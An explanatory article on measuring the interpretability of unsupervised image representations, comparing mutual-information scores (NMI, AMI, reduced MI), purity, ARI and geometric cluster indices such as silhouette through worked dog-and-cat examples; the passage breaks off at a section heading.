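# Scoring the interpretability of unsupervised latent representations: mutual information, cluster coherence and their limits

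## What is scored: representations, clusters, labels and shared information

A latent representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model computes for an input such as a photograph, a sound recording or a document. The latent space is the space of all such vectors. Inputs that the model processes in similar ways get vectors that lie close together, so the space has dense regions, gaps, and directions along which some property changes. When people supply labels for training, they know at least which distinctions the model had to learn. An unsupervised model learns without labels, so people still do not know what its latent space encodes when training ends. Researchers have therefore devised scores for how closely such a space follows distinctions people understand. Most measure either the information the vectors share with human labels or the quality of the clusters the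 vectors form.

### From a photograph to a vector

DINO, a family of image models from Meta, learns from photographs by comparing altered copies of each one. According to *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026), the procedure makes several views of an image, for instance by cropping it, and feeds them to two networks, a student and a teacher. Each network turns its view into a list of probabilities. Training then adjusts the student's parameters so that its probabilities come closer to the teacher's for other views of the same photograph. Training uses no labels such as "dog", and the probabilities don't correspond to named categories.

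After training, researchers remove the layer that produced the probabilities and keep the vector that layer took as input. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way from raw pixels in *DINOv3*. Its vector for an image has 4,096 entries, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025).

One cannot know beforehand what the 4,096 numbers stand for, because the training objective rewards anything that stays the same across the views of one photograph. The animal's species stays the same, but the grass, the light and the lens blur may too, and the objective does not favour the properties that people care about. For this reason, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, collect labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures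 and photographic style. With labels for species alone, one could not detect that a model sorts photographs by lighting.

Pictures of the latent space give some idea of how interpretable it is. Siméoni and colleagues colour an aerial photograph according to DINOv3's vectors, and roads, houses and greenery come out in visibly different colours. But it is hard to rank twenty models by eye, so researchers want a numerical score.

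### Unit, reference and statistic

Any interpretability score depends on three choices. One is the unit, the part of the space that gets the score. The unit may be a cluster (a group of inputs whose vectors lie close together), a single dimension (one entry of the vector), or the whole vector. The mutual information gap (MIG), for example, compares single dimensions and is high when one is far more informative than any other about a property such as size.

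The researcher compares the unit with a reference, which can be human labels, the geometry of the space itself, or the judgements of people who look at the inputs. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a textbook chapter, separates internal criteria, which use only the similarity of items within and between clusters, from external criteria, which compare the clusters with classes that people defined. It adds that good internal scores do not guarantee useful clusters, and that testing with users is the most direct evaluation but is expensive.

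The statistic is the formula that turns the comparison into a number. Two papers can report on the "interpretability" of the same model and differ in all of these choices.

The word "coherence" causes the most confusion about the reference. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the user guide of a popular Python library, describes the summed squared distance between vectors and their cluster centres as a measure of how "internally coherent" the clusters are. This is geometric cohesion, which refers to how compact clusters are, and usually also how separate they are from each other, regardless of what they mean. The silhouette measures it without labels by comparing an item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

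Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, use "semantic coherence" in a different sense, to mean how often people can correctly pick which of two new images belongs to a cluster after seeing ten images from it. Only one of the two belongs, so guessing gives 50%. The person need not be able to name what the images have in common.

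Topic coherence comes from text analysis, where a topic is a weighted list of words. It measures how strongly a topic's highest-weighted words occur together in a reference collection of documents. For example, a topic with the top words "referee", "penalty" and "goalkeeper" would score well in a collection of newspapers. The calculation doesn't require distances in a latent space or a human participant.

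These properties do not always occur together. Photographs with the same faint sensor noise might form a very tight cluster that no person could learn to recognise. Photographs of dogs might spread across a long, thin region with poor geometric cohesion, even though a child could sort them.

### Making the clusters

Most latent spaces do not come with clusters, so the researcher has to make them, usually with K-means. This method divides the vectors into K groups, with K chosen in advance. According to the scikit-learn guide, the algorithm starts with K provisional centres, which in the simplest version are vectors picked from the dataset. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the centres hardly move.

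The guide also lists the weaknesses of K-means. The algorithm always converges, but sometimes only to a local optimum that depends on the starting centres, so practitioners often run it several times. It handles elongated or irregular groups badly. Straight-line distances become inflated in spaces with very many dimensions, so the guide suggests compressing the vectors first. A score computed on K-means clusters therefore depends on both the space and the clustering. A low score may mean that the model learned nothing people recognise, or that K-means split a recognisable group.

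### Fifty dogs and fifty cats

Suppose a dataset holds 50 photographs of dogs and 50 of cats. A model has computed a vector for each, and K-means with K = 2 has produced these clusters:

| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 40 | 10 |
| Cluster B | 10 | 40 |

The simplest form of purity, majority purity, gives each cluster its most common label and measures the fraction of items that have their cluster's label. Here, 40 + 40 of the 100 items do, so majority purity is 0.8. This figure needs a baseline, because majority purity cannot fall below 0.5 when there are two species in equal numbers.

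Entropy is the average uncertainty about the value of a variable. For a variable Y whose values have probabilities p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

measured in bits; natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats. Before anyone looks at the clusters, a photograph drawn at random is a dog or a cat with probability ½ each, and the entropy of the label is 1 bit, as for a fair coin. The entropy of the cluster assignment is also 1 bit, since the clusters are equally large.

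Now suppose someone learns that the photograph lies in cluster A. The chances become 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy that remains is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. Cluster B is the mirror image and leaves the same amount. Mutual information (MI) is the reduction:

MI = H(label) − H(label given cluster) ≈ 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

Knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the cluster by the same amount. Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides MI by an average of the two entropies, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Both entropies are 1 bit here, so NMI is also about 0.28.

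The same table of counts gives a majority purity of 0.8 and an MI of 0.28 bits. Both are correct, and they differ because entropy falls slowly at first as a guess gets better. With clusters of 45/5 and 5/45, purity would be 0.9 and MI only 0.53 bits. The two statistics can also rank clusterings differently. The textbook chapter's example, which has 17 items of three classes in three clusters, gets a purity of 0.71 and an NMI of 0.36, so the dogs and cats clustering is better by purity but worse by NMI.

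A second version of purity is 1 − H/log K, where H is the entropy of the labels inside the cluster and K, in this formula, is the number of possible labels. Strehl (2002), in *External (model-free, semi-supervised) Quality*, defines both versions but keeps the name "purity" for the majority share. He argues for the entropy version because it takes in the whole distribution of labels. A cluster of half dogs and half cats has the same majority share as one with half dogs and the rest scattered over fifty other species, and only the entropy version gives them different scores. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi call the entropy version purity, and they use the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Cluster A, with its 40 dogs and 10 cats, scores 0.28 when there are two possible labels, but would score 0.93 with 1,000 because the denominator is larger.

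The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of items. A set of 100 photographs has 4,950 pairs, and 1,650 of them share both a cluster and a species. Random clusters of the same sizes would give about 1,213 such pairs on average, and a perfect match would give 2,450. ARI is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the clustering achieves, which here is (1,650 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213), or about 0.35. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) similarly corrects MI for chance.

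An absurd clustering brings out why anyone would normalise or adjust. Let each of the 100 photographs be a cluster of its own:

| Score | Two clusters | 100 clusters of one image |
|---|---|---|
| Majority purity | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Entropy purity (two labels) | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| MI, in bits | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| NMI (arithmetic mean) | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| ARI | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Both purities and MI reach their maximum, because identifying the photograph also identifies its species. The entropy of the cluster assignment has grown to 6.6 bits, which lowers NMI, but not by much.

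### Reading labels from the whole vector

MI could be defined between the full vector and the label, without clusters, but Laina, Asano and Vedaldi point out that the raw pixels would then score at least as high as any vector computed from them, because no processing step can add information about the label. A useful score therefore has to restrict how the information may be extracted, and one way to do this is to replace each vector with the number of its cluster.

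The linear probe instead restricts the reader to a linear classifier, which learns to predict a label from the latent vector while the model stays frozen. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) follows the standard recipe of training a single linear layer on the frozen vectors of ImageNet photographs for 100 passes through the data, then reporting the share of validation images it classifies correctly. Siméoni and colleagues chart the field's progress using such results, and their chart shows that models trained without labels have caught up with the accuracy plateau of recent years.

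A probe and a clustering can give different results on the same vectors. Suppose species shifts the vectors slightly in one direction, while an indoor or outdoor background shifts them a long way in another. K-means with K = 2 will divide the photographs mostly by background. A probe trained on the species labels can detect the small shift and may classify all 100 animals correctly. High probe accuracy is good evidence that the information is present and easy to extract with labels. It is much weaker evidence that the vectors group by species on their own, and no evidence about concepts missing from the label set.

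### The same names for different recipes

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that earlier surveys agree on the lack of unified evaluation metrics. Even normalized mutual information (NMI) has several definitions. The scikit-learn documentation for *normalized_mutual_info_score* lists four options for the denominator: the minimum, geometric mean, arithmetic mean or maximum of the two entropies. The default changed from the geometric to the arithmetic mean in version 0.22. All four options give the same score for the two clusters of dogs and cats, but for the 100 single-photograph clusters they give 1.00, 0.39, 0.26 and 0.15, respectively. When the number of clusters is far from the number of labels, an NMI score is therefore hard to interpret unless the choice of denominator is reported.

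Newer tools report many scores together. LatentVerse, the software presented in *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), takes a file of vectors and optional labels and returns a report. For clusters, it gives the silhouette, the Davies-Bouldin index (another geometric score, where lower is better), NMI, and "cluster learnability", which is the accuracy of a linear probe. A separate test for single dimensions includes MIG. On simulated vectors with five well-separated groups that matched the labels, the silhouette was 0.89 and both NMI and learnability were 1.00. On vectors without structure, the silhouette and NMI fell to nearly 0 and learnability fell to 0.23, close to the 0.20 expected from guessing. These results confirm that the software works, but they don't show how to interpret the scores when geometry and labels conflict, because the simulation was designed to make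 them agree.

Three researchers tried LatentVerse on data from their own fields. One could not tell whether the groups on the screen were clusters the software found or classes from the label file. The silhouette score for clusters measures how well the clustering algorithm divided the space, while the score for classes measures whether items with the same label lie close together. The developers have since marked the difference on the screen.

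*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) presents a visualisation tool of the same name, which has its own scoring formula. Athreya and Rosen apply it to networks trained with labels, though the calculation would work for any latent space. The tool links all vectors that lie closer together than some threshold and treats each linked group as a cluster. It chooses the threshold that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity, where purity is the majority share. Athreya and Rosen say they chose these weights because they gave the best balance in their experiments. On the photographs of dogs and cats, the formula gives 0.80 for the two clusters and 0.71 for the 100 single images, which is a high score for a grouping that puts no images together. Because the labels select the threshold, the tool displays the clusters that make the space look best.

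"Homogeneity" is more seriously misleading because scikit-learn and HOLE define it differently. In scikit-learn, it is an entropy measure of whether each cluster contains a single class, and the two clusters score 0.28. In HOLE, it is the share of items that lie in the main cluster of their class, and the same clusters score 0.80. For the 100 single photographs, scikit-learn's homogeneity is a perfect 1.00 and HOLE's is 0.02. HOLE's measure is closer to what scikit-learn calls completeness, which is whether all members of a class end up in one cluster.

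Careful reporting would clear up most of this, but it would not show whether the reference is a good enough standard to score against. The Stanford chapter calls labelled classes a "surrogate for user judgments", and Strehl remarks that Yahoo's former web directory, a common reference for clustering web pages, was certainly not the best structure possible. A model might group photographs in a way that people grasp at once but no label set contains, or it might closely match a label set with groups that people find baffling. The formulas therefore cannot determine whether a space becomes easier for a person to understand when its score rises, and the evidence on these scores has to answer that question.

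## Mathematical results on mutual information scores

Theorems and small worked examples show which changes to the vectors, the clusters or the dataset can change a mutual information (MI) score without making the space any more or less understandable, and which scramble the space without changing the score. Some of these effects are large enough to reverse a ranking.

### Information that processing cannot add

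The data processing inequality is a theorem about a variable X, a variable Y and any function t of X:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I stands for MI. Nothing that one computes from X can share more information with Y than X itself does.

This theorem is why, as noted earlier, raw pixels score at least as high as any vector computed from them. In the dataset of 50 dogs and 50 cats, no two photographs are the same, so the pixels identify the photograph and therefore the species. Their MI with the label is 1 bit, the maximum. An untrained network with random parameters also reaches 1 bit if it gives each photograph a different vector. Unrestricted MI therefore cannot be used to distinguish a good representation from an untrained one or from the raw pixels.

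The inequality also implies that MI stays the same when any invertible function is applied to the vectors, however complicated the function is. Applying the function cannot raise MI, and neither can reversing it, so applying it cannot have lowered MI.

A vector can keep all its mutual information (MI) with a label even when no single entry carries any. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dogs and cats, with half of each species photographed in bright light. The first entry of a vector is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the second is +1 for a bright photograph and −1 for a dark one. If we replace the first entry with the product of the two, it becomes +1 for dogs in bright photographs and cats in dark ones, and neither entry alone carries any information about species. The vector's MI with species is still 1 bit, because multiplying the new first entry by the second recovers the original.

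Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the same point with encryption. A message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, has the same MI with any label as the plain text has, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. The plain text is far easier for any actual person or program to use. MI measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could find out, which can be much more than the people trying to interpret a representation could.

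### Limiting the reader

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with a stated family of predictors, V. Each predictor takes an input and gives a probability to every possible label. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss that any predictor in V can reach when it receives X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X. The family must include predictors that ignore their input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary MI.

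Restricting V to linear classifiers that output probabilities changes the result for the two-entry vectors. With the original vectors, such a classifier can put a large weight on the first entry and bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. After the rewriting, no weighting of the two entries does better than a constant guess of 50%, so the usable information is 0.

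Familiar measures are special cases of usable information. For a numerical target, Xu and colleagues restrict the predictor to linear functions that predict the mean, with a fixed Gaussian spread around it. Usable information then equals the share of variance that a linear regression explains, multiplied by the total variance. The clustering scores also fit the definition if the predictor receives only the cluster number and may assign any probabilities to the species. For the earlier pair of mixed clusters, its best prediction is each species' share of the cluster, and the usable information equals the MI of 0.28 bits.

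Quantising the vectors into clusters and training a linear probe both restrict how information can be extracted from the vectors, but rescaling can affect them differently. Multiplying one entry of every vector by 100 need not change a linear classifier's predictions, because the classifier can divide its weight for that entry by 100. K-means depends on distances, so it may group the photographs quite differently, and the MI between its clusters and the labels may rise or fall. A K-means score therefore depends partly on the scale of the entries, which an analyst can change without retraining anything.

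Xu and colleagues say their measure violates the data processing inequality, since decryption can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes this description, arguing that a feature creates no new information and "can only make existing information more usable". The disagreement is about wording, because the inequality holds for MI and doesn't apply to usable information, which is a different quantity.

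*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", and this dependence on the observer is also its weakness as a measure of interpretability. The theory allows almost any family V and gives no reason to think that linear classifiers, or lookup tables over K-means clusters, resemble a person looking at photographs. A researcher who picks a family is guessing what people find easy, and only experiments with people can test that guess.

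### More clusters, never less information

The data processing inequality also applies to clusters. Merging two clusters is a function of the cluster number, so it cannot raise MI with the labels. It follows that splitting a cluster cannot lower MI, even if the split matches no distinction that people recognise.

Suppose a finer clustering of the same 100 photographs divides each of the two mixed clusters by species. There are now four pure clusters, of 40 dogs, 10 cats, 10 dogs and 40 cats. Each one determines the species, so MI rises from 0.28 bits to the full 1 bit. The entropy of the cluster assignment rises as well, from 1 to 1.72 bits, and normalised mutual information (NMI) is

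1 / ((1 + 1.72) / 2) ≈ 0.73.

The higher score seems fair, since the clustering has improved. But if the splitting continues until each of the 100 photographs has its own cluster, MI stays at 1 bit and NMI falls to 0.26, only slightly below its value for the two mixed clusters.

K-means doesn't just split its old clusters when K increases, so MI can fall from one K to the next. MI still tends to rise with K, and researchers who vary K on image and speech models find that their scores change with it.

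### What chance contributes

Finite datasets also bias MI estimates upward. If clusters and labels are independent, their true MI is zero. In a sample, however, label proportions almost always differ between clusters by chance, and any such difference makes the estimated MI positive.

One can estimate the size of this effect. Lumina's *estimation of mutual information*, a software company's page on the subject, notes that for independent variables 2N times the estimated MI, in nats, follows a chi-squared distribution, where N is the number of items. For K clusters and C labels this distribution has (K − 1)(C − 1) degrees of freedom, and its mean equals that number. The expected MI from chance alone is therefore roughly

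(K − 1)(C − 1) / 2N nats.

For the two clusters of dogs and cats, the formula gives 0.005 nats, which is negligible. For Lumina's example, which has ten values for each variable and only 100 items, it gives about 0.4 nats for variables that share no information. With 1,000 clusters, the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 1.28 million photographs, it gives about 0.39 nats.

The rule is reliable only while its result is small. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, derived the exact expectation. They hold the sizes of all clusters and classes fixed and consider every way of shuffling the items among them. For a cluster of size a and a class of size b, the number of shared items n then has the probability

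P(n) = C(a, n) · C(N − a, b − n) / C(N, b),

where C(a, n) counts the ways to choose n items out of a. The expected MI is the sum, over all pairs of cluster and class and all possible n, of P(n) · (n/N) · log(N·n / (a·b)). For 1,000 equal clusters and 1,000 equal classes of 1.28 million photographs this comes to about 0.45 nats, somewhat more than the rough rule gives. The entropy of either grouping is 6.9 nats, so random clusters would get an NMI of about 0.07.

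The score that random clusters get depends heavily on the number of photographs. With 1,000 random clusters and 50,000 photographs instead of 1.28 million, the exact formula gives a mutual information of about 3.0 nats and an NMI of 0.44. The rough rule would give 10 nats, which is more than the maximum. An NMI of 0.44 can therefore arise by chance on a small test set, but it would be strong evidence of a relation on the large training set.

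Vinh and colleagues confirmed the pattern by simulation. They fixed a "true" clustering and generated 10,000 random ones for each value of K. The average NMI of the random clusterings rose steadily with K, and more steeply when there were few items per cluster. With random assignment, a solution with seven clusters had a better chance of scoring highest than a solution with three. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) stayed close to zero throughout.

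Their remedy is adjusted mutual information (AMI), which subtracts the expected value E from both parts of the fraction:

AMI = (MI − E) / (mean of the two entropies − E).

Random clusters now score 0 on average, and a perfect match still scores 1. Shuffling the photographs among the 100 single-photograph clusters doesn't change the MI, because a cluster of one photograph is always pure. The expected MI therefore equals the actual MI of 1 bit, so the numerator and the AMI are both 0. The four pure clusters still have an AMI of 0.73, because chance accounts for only 0.02 bits of their MI.

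The shuffling model is artificial, as Vinh and colleagues admit, because hardly any clustering algorithm works with cluster sizes fixed in advance. But AMI still averaged close to zero on their random clusterings, whose sizes weren't fixed. In a longer 2010 paper with the same main title, Vinh, Epps and Bailey stress that the correction matters most when there are few data points relative to the number of clusters. scikit-learn also warns users that its NMI function doesn't adjust for chance and that AMI may be preferable. Anyone who reports NMI with large K should at least also report the score of random clusters of the same sizes.

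### The cost of the table

Reduced mutual information makes a similar correction. *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) introduces it by treating MI as a saving in communication. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the species in all 100 photographs to a receiver who already knows the clusters. MI is supposed to be the number of bits per photograph that the receiver's knowledge saves. But the clusters help only if the receiver also knows how many dogs and cats each one holds. The sender therefore has to transmit these counts too, in what statisticians call a contingency table, and ordinary MI leaves out the bits needed to send them.

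In the dog and cat example, the sender and receiver both know that there are 50 of each animal. Without clusters, there are about 10²⁹ ways to assign the labels, so the message needs 96.3 bits. With the two mixed clusters, the sender first gives the number of dogs in cluster A, which determines the whole table. This number can be anything from 0 to 50, so it takes 5.7 bits. Specifying which 10 photographs in A are cats and which 10 in B are dogs takes another 66.5 bits. The total is 72.2 bits, 24.2 fewer than without clusters. This is a saving of 0.24 bits per photograph, compared with the 0.28 that MI gives.

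The four pure clusters have 4,521 possible tables. Identifying the right one takes 12.1 bits and nothing else needs to be sent, which saves 0.84 bits per photograph. For the 100 singletons, the table of counts is just the list of labels, so sending it takes the same 96.3 bits as before and saves nothing.

| Clustering | MI, bits | NMI | AMI | Reduced MI, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixed clusters | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
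| Four pure clusters | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 100 clusters of one image | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Reduced MI can also be negative. If both clusters held 25 dogs and 25 cats, the table would still take 5.7 bits but would save only about 2.7 bits elsewhere, making the whole message 3 bits longer. A negative value means that the clusters carry no useful information about the labels. Ordinary MI is never negative and has no such threshold.

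The figures in the last column assume the simplest code, which gives every possible table a code of equal length. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2024) point out in *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* that one can compute only an upper bound on the information needed to encode the table, so reduced MI depends on how good the code is. They give a better code, which comes close to the ideal when clusters and labels largely agree. A paper that reports reduced MI should therefore name the code it uses.

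### Which entropy to divide by

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman find two biases in normalized mutual information (NMI). The first is that it leaves out the information needed to describe the contingency table. The second is that it divides the mutual information by an average of two entropies, one of which is the entropy of the clustering being tested. A clustering with more clusters, or more evenly sized ones, has higher entropy, which lowers its score even when the extra clusters are informative.

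Suppose one model sorts the 100 photographs without error into large dogs, small dogs, long-haired cats and short-haired cats, 25 of each. A second model sorts them into dogs and cats but puts two of each in the wrong cluster. Against the species labels, the first clustering has the higher MI, 1 bit against 0.76. But its own entropy is 2 bits, so its NMI is only 0.67, below the second clustering's 0.76. The first model scores lower because it makes more distinctions than the label set contains, though a person might well find them meaningful.

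Jerdee and colleagues propose an asymmetric normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends only on the labels and so does not change the ranking of clusterings. For ordinary MI, this quantity is the entropy of the labels, and the result is the fraction of the information in the labels that can be recovered from the clusters. For reduced MI, it is the value that a perfect copy of the labels would get. With the simple code from above, the model with four clean groups scores 0.91 and the model with four errors scores 0.77.

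The two corrections have to be used together. Asymmetric normalisation of ordinary MI would give the 100 singletons a perfect score of 1.00. The usual denominator lowers their score to 0.26, so one bias of NMI partly offsets the other.

The three researchers tested how much this matters in practice by generating artificial networks of 200 to 51,200 nodes with known communities, which are groups of densely connected nodes, and running several algorithms to try to recover them. They scored the results with ordinary, adjusted and reduced MI, each with symmetric and asymmetric normalisation. Where the communities were distinct and the networks large, the InfoMap algorithm scored highest on all six measures. Elsewhere, the top-scoring algorithm depended on the measure. Ordinary NMI was mostly highest for modularity maximisation, another standard method, with a setting that produces many small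 communities. Asymmetric reduced MI was highest for the same method with its standard setting, which came closer to the true number of communities.

Ordinary NMI failed most clearly where the communities were too faint for any algorithm to find. Most of the measures were correctly negative there, but NMI still indicated structure for the method that made many small groups. AMI and reduced MI mostly agreed, though AMI scores were somewhat higher in this faint region. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* reaches the same conclusion about NMI through a separate mathematical argument, and finds that the bias is most pronounced when an algorithm detects more groups than exist.

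None of these tests involved a neural network, but the results still apply because each measure depends only on the table of counts, not on whether the items are nodes or photographs. However, the bias will usually not change a ranking of image models if they all have the same K and similar cluster sizes, because the corrections will be nearly equal.

### Equal averages, unequal odds

AMI and ARI give random clusterings an average score of zero for every K. *p-value Adjustment for Monotonous, Unbiased, and Fast Clustering Comparison* (Klede, Altstidl and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does not make comparisons between different values of K fair. Two sets of random scores can have the same average but differ in spread or shape, and one set will then have the higher score in more than its share of comparisons.

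The smallest example has four items, which the reference clustering divides into two pairs. It compares a random division of the items into two groups with a random division into three. An unbiased measure would score the two-group division higher half the time. NMI does so in 1 case out of 7, and AMI and ARI do so in 11 out of 21, or about 52%, so the adjustment removes most of the bias but not all of it. In a larger simulation with 500 items, a reference of ten equal clusters, and random clusterings of 2 to 22 clusters, AMI and ARI again selected some numbers of clusters more often than others.

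Klede and colleagues propose scoring a clustering by the proportion of random shuffles that it outscores. They prove that this measure treats all random clusterings equally, and that the version based on the Rand index always rises when a clustering moves closer to the reference, whereas an earlier correction, standardised mutual information, could fall. Computing exact values is infeasible even for small datasets, so users need an approximation. In a dataset of a million photographs, a clustering with almost any real relation to the labels will outscore nearly all shuffles, so the scores crowd together just below 1 and barely reflect the strength of the relation.

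On real data the remaining bias looks modest. Klede and colleagues ran K-means with various K on images of handwritten digits and photographs of faces, repeated this with 1,000 random starts, and each time kept the clustering that scored best against the true labels. With every measure, the best-scoring clustering had too many clusters on average. This is partly legitimate, since extra clusters give K-means more chances to reproduce the boundaries between classes. The excess was larger with the unadjusted Rand index and ARI than with the new measure, but they call the difference between ARI and the new measure "subtle" and do not think it overturns existing assessments. Someone who compares models at the same K can use AMI or ARI without much worry, but someone who uses either to choose K should expect a value that is too high.

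### Vectors without clusters

All these corrections apply to tables of counts. Estimating MI directly from a continuous vector, such as DINOv3's 4,096 numbers, would avoid the arbitrary choice of clusters, but McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that such an estimate can guarantee little.

For continuous variables, MI is the least upper bound of the values one can get by sorting each variable into bins, over all possible ways of binning. K-means is one way of binning, so the true MI between clusters and labels is a lower bound on the true MI between vectors and labels. (The value from a finite sample may still overshoot, for the reasons of chance above.) Many estimators work in this spirit and try to return a value that lies safely below the true MI. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that does so with 99% confidence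 for every possible distribution of the data. Given N samples, where N is at least 50, the value it returns will with at least 96% probability be no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats.

The reasoning resembles the birthday paradox. If someone draws 1,000 numbered tickets from a bag, with replacement, and never sees the same number twice, the bag may hold billions of tickets. But a bag of four million would also produce no repeats in about 88% of such trials, so a cautious observer cannot claim that the bag holds many more than that. The number of tickets one can safely claim grows with the square of the number of draws, N, so its logarithm, the entropy, grows as 2 ln N. MI cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so any guaranteed lower bound on MI is also a lower bound on entropy and has the same ceiling.

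For 1.28 million photographs the ceiling is 33 nats. This does not affect comparisons with an ordinary label set, because MI with C labels cannot exceed ln C, which is 6.9 nats for the ImageNet classes. The ceiling matters when both variables contain a lot of information, such as a vector and the whole image, or the vectors of two models. Guaranteeing an MI of even 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that training methods that maximise MI likewise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the MI.

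The theorem also contradicts a claim by the developers of MINE, a popular estimator that trains a neural network to find a lower bound. They had stated that a moderate number of samples was enough for an accurate result, and McAllester and Stratos found the error in the developers' proof. The theorem does not rule out estimates without guarantees or methods that assume something about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without guarantees, which estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. In their experiments on synthetic data, it did better than the lower bounds.

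Usable information is not subject to this ceiling because it counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can extract. Xu and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently simple family, the gap between the estimate and the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of samples halves it. For linear predictors with bounded weights, their bound depends on the maximum length of the vectors but not otherwise on their number of entries. The guarantee assumes that all the samples come from one distribution. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* similarly notes that, in practice, the usual estimate assumes that the data used to fit the predictor and the held-out test data have the same distribution. The guarantee therefore does not cover a linear probe trained on studio portraits of dogs and tested on holiday snapshots.

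## Tests of cluster geometry scores such as silhouette

Mutual information (MI) depends on whether two vectors differ, not on how far apart they are in the latent space. Geometric scores use distances and need no labels, so they appeal to researchers who have no labels or distrust the ones they have. Researchers designed these scores to compare clusterings within a single latent space, but now often use them to compare the latent spaces of different models. Theory and tests on biological data both show that this second use is unreliable.

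### Three formulas

For the silhouette, let a be an item's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

An item at distance 1 from its own cluster and 4 from the nearest other cluster has a silhouette score of (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. If the distances were swapped, it would score −0.75, which suggests it belongs in the other cluster. Equal distances give 0. The silhouette of a clustering is the average over all items. *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena, 2022) also describes a version that averages within each cluster first, so that small clusters count as much as large ones.

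For each pair of clusters, the Davies-Bouldin index adds the average distance of each cluster's members from their own centre and divides the sum by the distance between the two centres. It then takes each cluster's highest ratio and averages these to give a score, where lower is better.

The Calinski-Harabasz index divides the spread of the cluster centres around the overall mean by the spread of the items around their own centres, both measured in squared distances, and corrects for the number of items and clusters. Higher values are better. For a fixed number of clusters, maximising this index is equivalent to minimising the K-means objective, as Gagolewski and colleagues point out, so it favours K-means over other clustering methods.

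### Stretching one axis

Four photographs are enough to show how much these scores depend on scale. Suppose the first entry of each vector is 0 for a dog and 4 for a cat, and the second is 0 for a dark photograph and 1 for a bright one. There is one photograph of each combination. Now multiply the second entry by 10:

| Space and grouping | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin (lower is better) | Calinski-Harabasz | MI with species, bits |
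|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, by species | 0.75 | 0.25 | 32 | 1 |
| Stretched, by species | −0.26 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Stretched, by brightness | 0.61 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 0 |

The species clusters hold the same photographs as before, so their MI stays at 1 bit. But all three geometric scores get much worse for the species clusters and are now better for the grouping by brightness, which carries no information about species.

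Without labels or some knowledge of the task, analysts have no reason to call either scale correct. Many rescale all entries to the same spread before clustering, and their silhouettes may differ greatly from those of analysts who don't. A reported silhouette is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the preprocessing.

### Preferred shapes

According to *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025), all three indices are higher for convex clusters, which have no dents or holes, than for others. Lower is better for Davies-Bouldin, so "higher" presumably means "better" in that case. A crescent of dog photographs wrapped around a ball of cat photographs would score badly, even with a clear gap between them, because the ends of the crescent lie far apart.

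The indices can also disagree. *A new approach for evaluating internal cluster validation indices* (2023) gives an example in which a hierarchical algorithm produced clusterings with different numbers of clusters. The silhouette and Calinski-Harabasz indices were both best at eight clusters, where the adjusted Rand index (ARI) with the reference classes was 0.79, while Davies-Bouldin was best at two clusters, where ARI was about 0. The silhouette's correlation with ARI also depended on the range of cluster numbers included. It was 0.50 across clusterings with 2 to 15 clusters, but −0.67 across those with 2 to 100.

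In a harsher test, Gagolewski and colleagues searched for the clustering that maximised each of 52 indices, with K fixed, on a large collection of benchmark datasets, rather than scoring the output of a few algorithms. They reasoned that a good index should be highest for clusterings close to those of experts, but many indices were highest for clusterings that matched the experts' poorly. Some indices favoured groups that overlapped heavily, and others favoured clusterings that mostly separated a few outliers from everything else. Calinski-Harabasz did well on two round clouds of points, the kind of data that suits it. They used expert groupings as the standard, although they allowed for several valid groupings of the same data.

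### What the axioms cover

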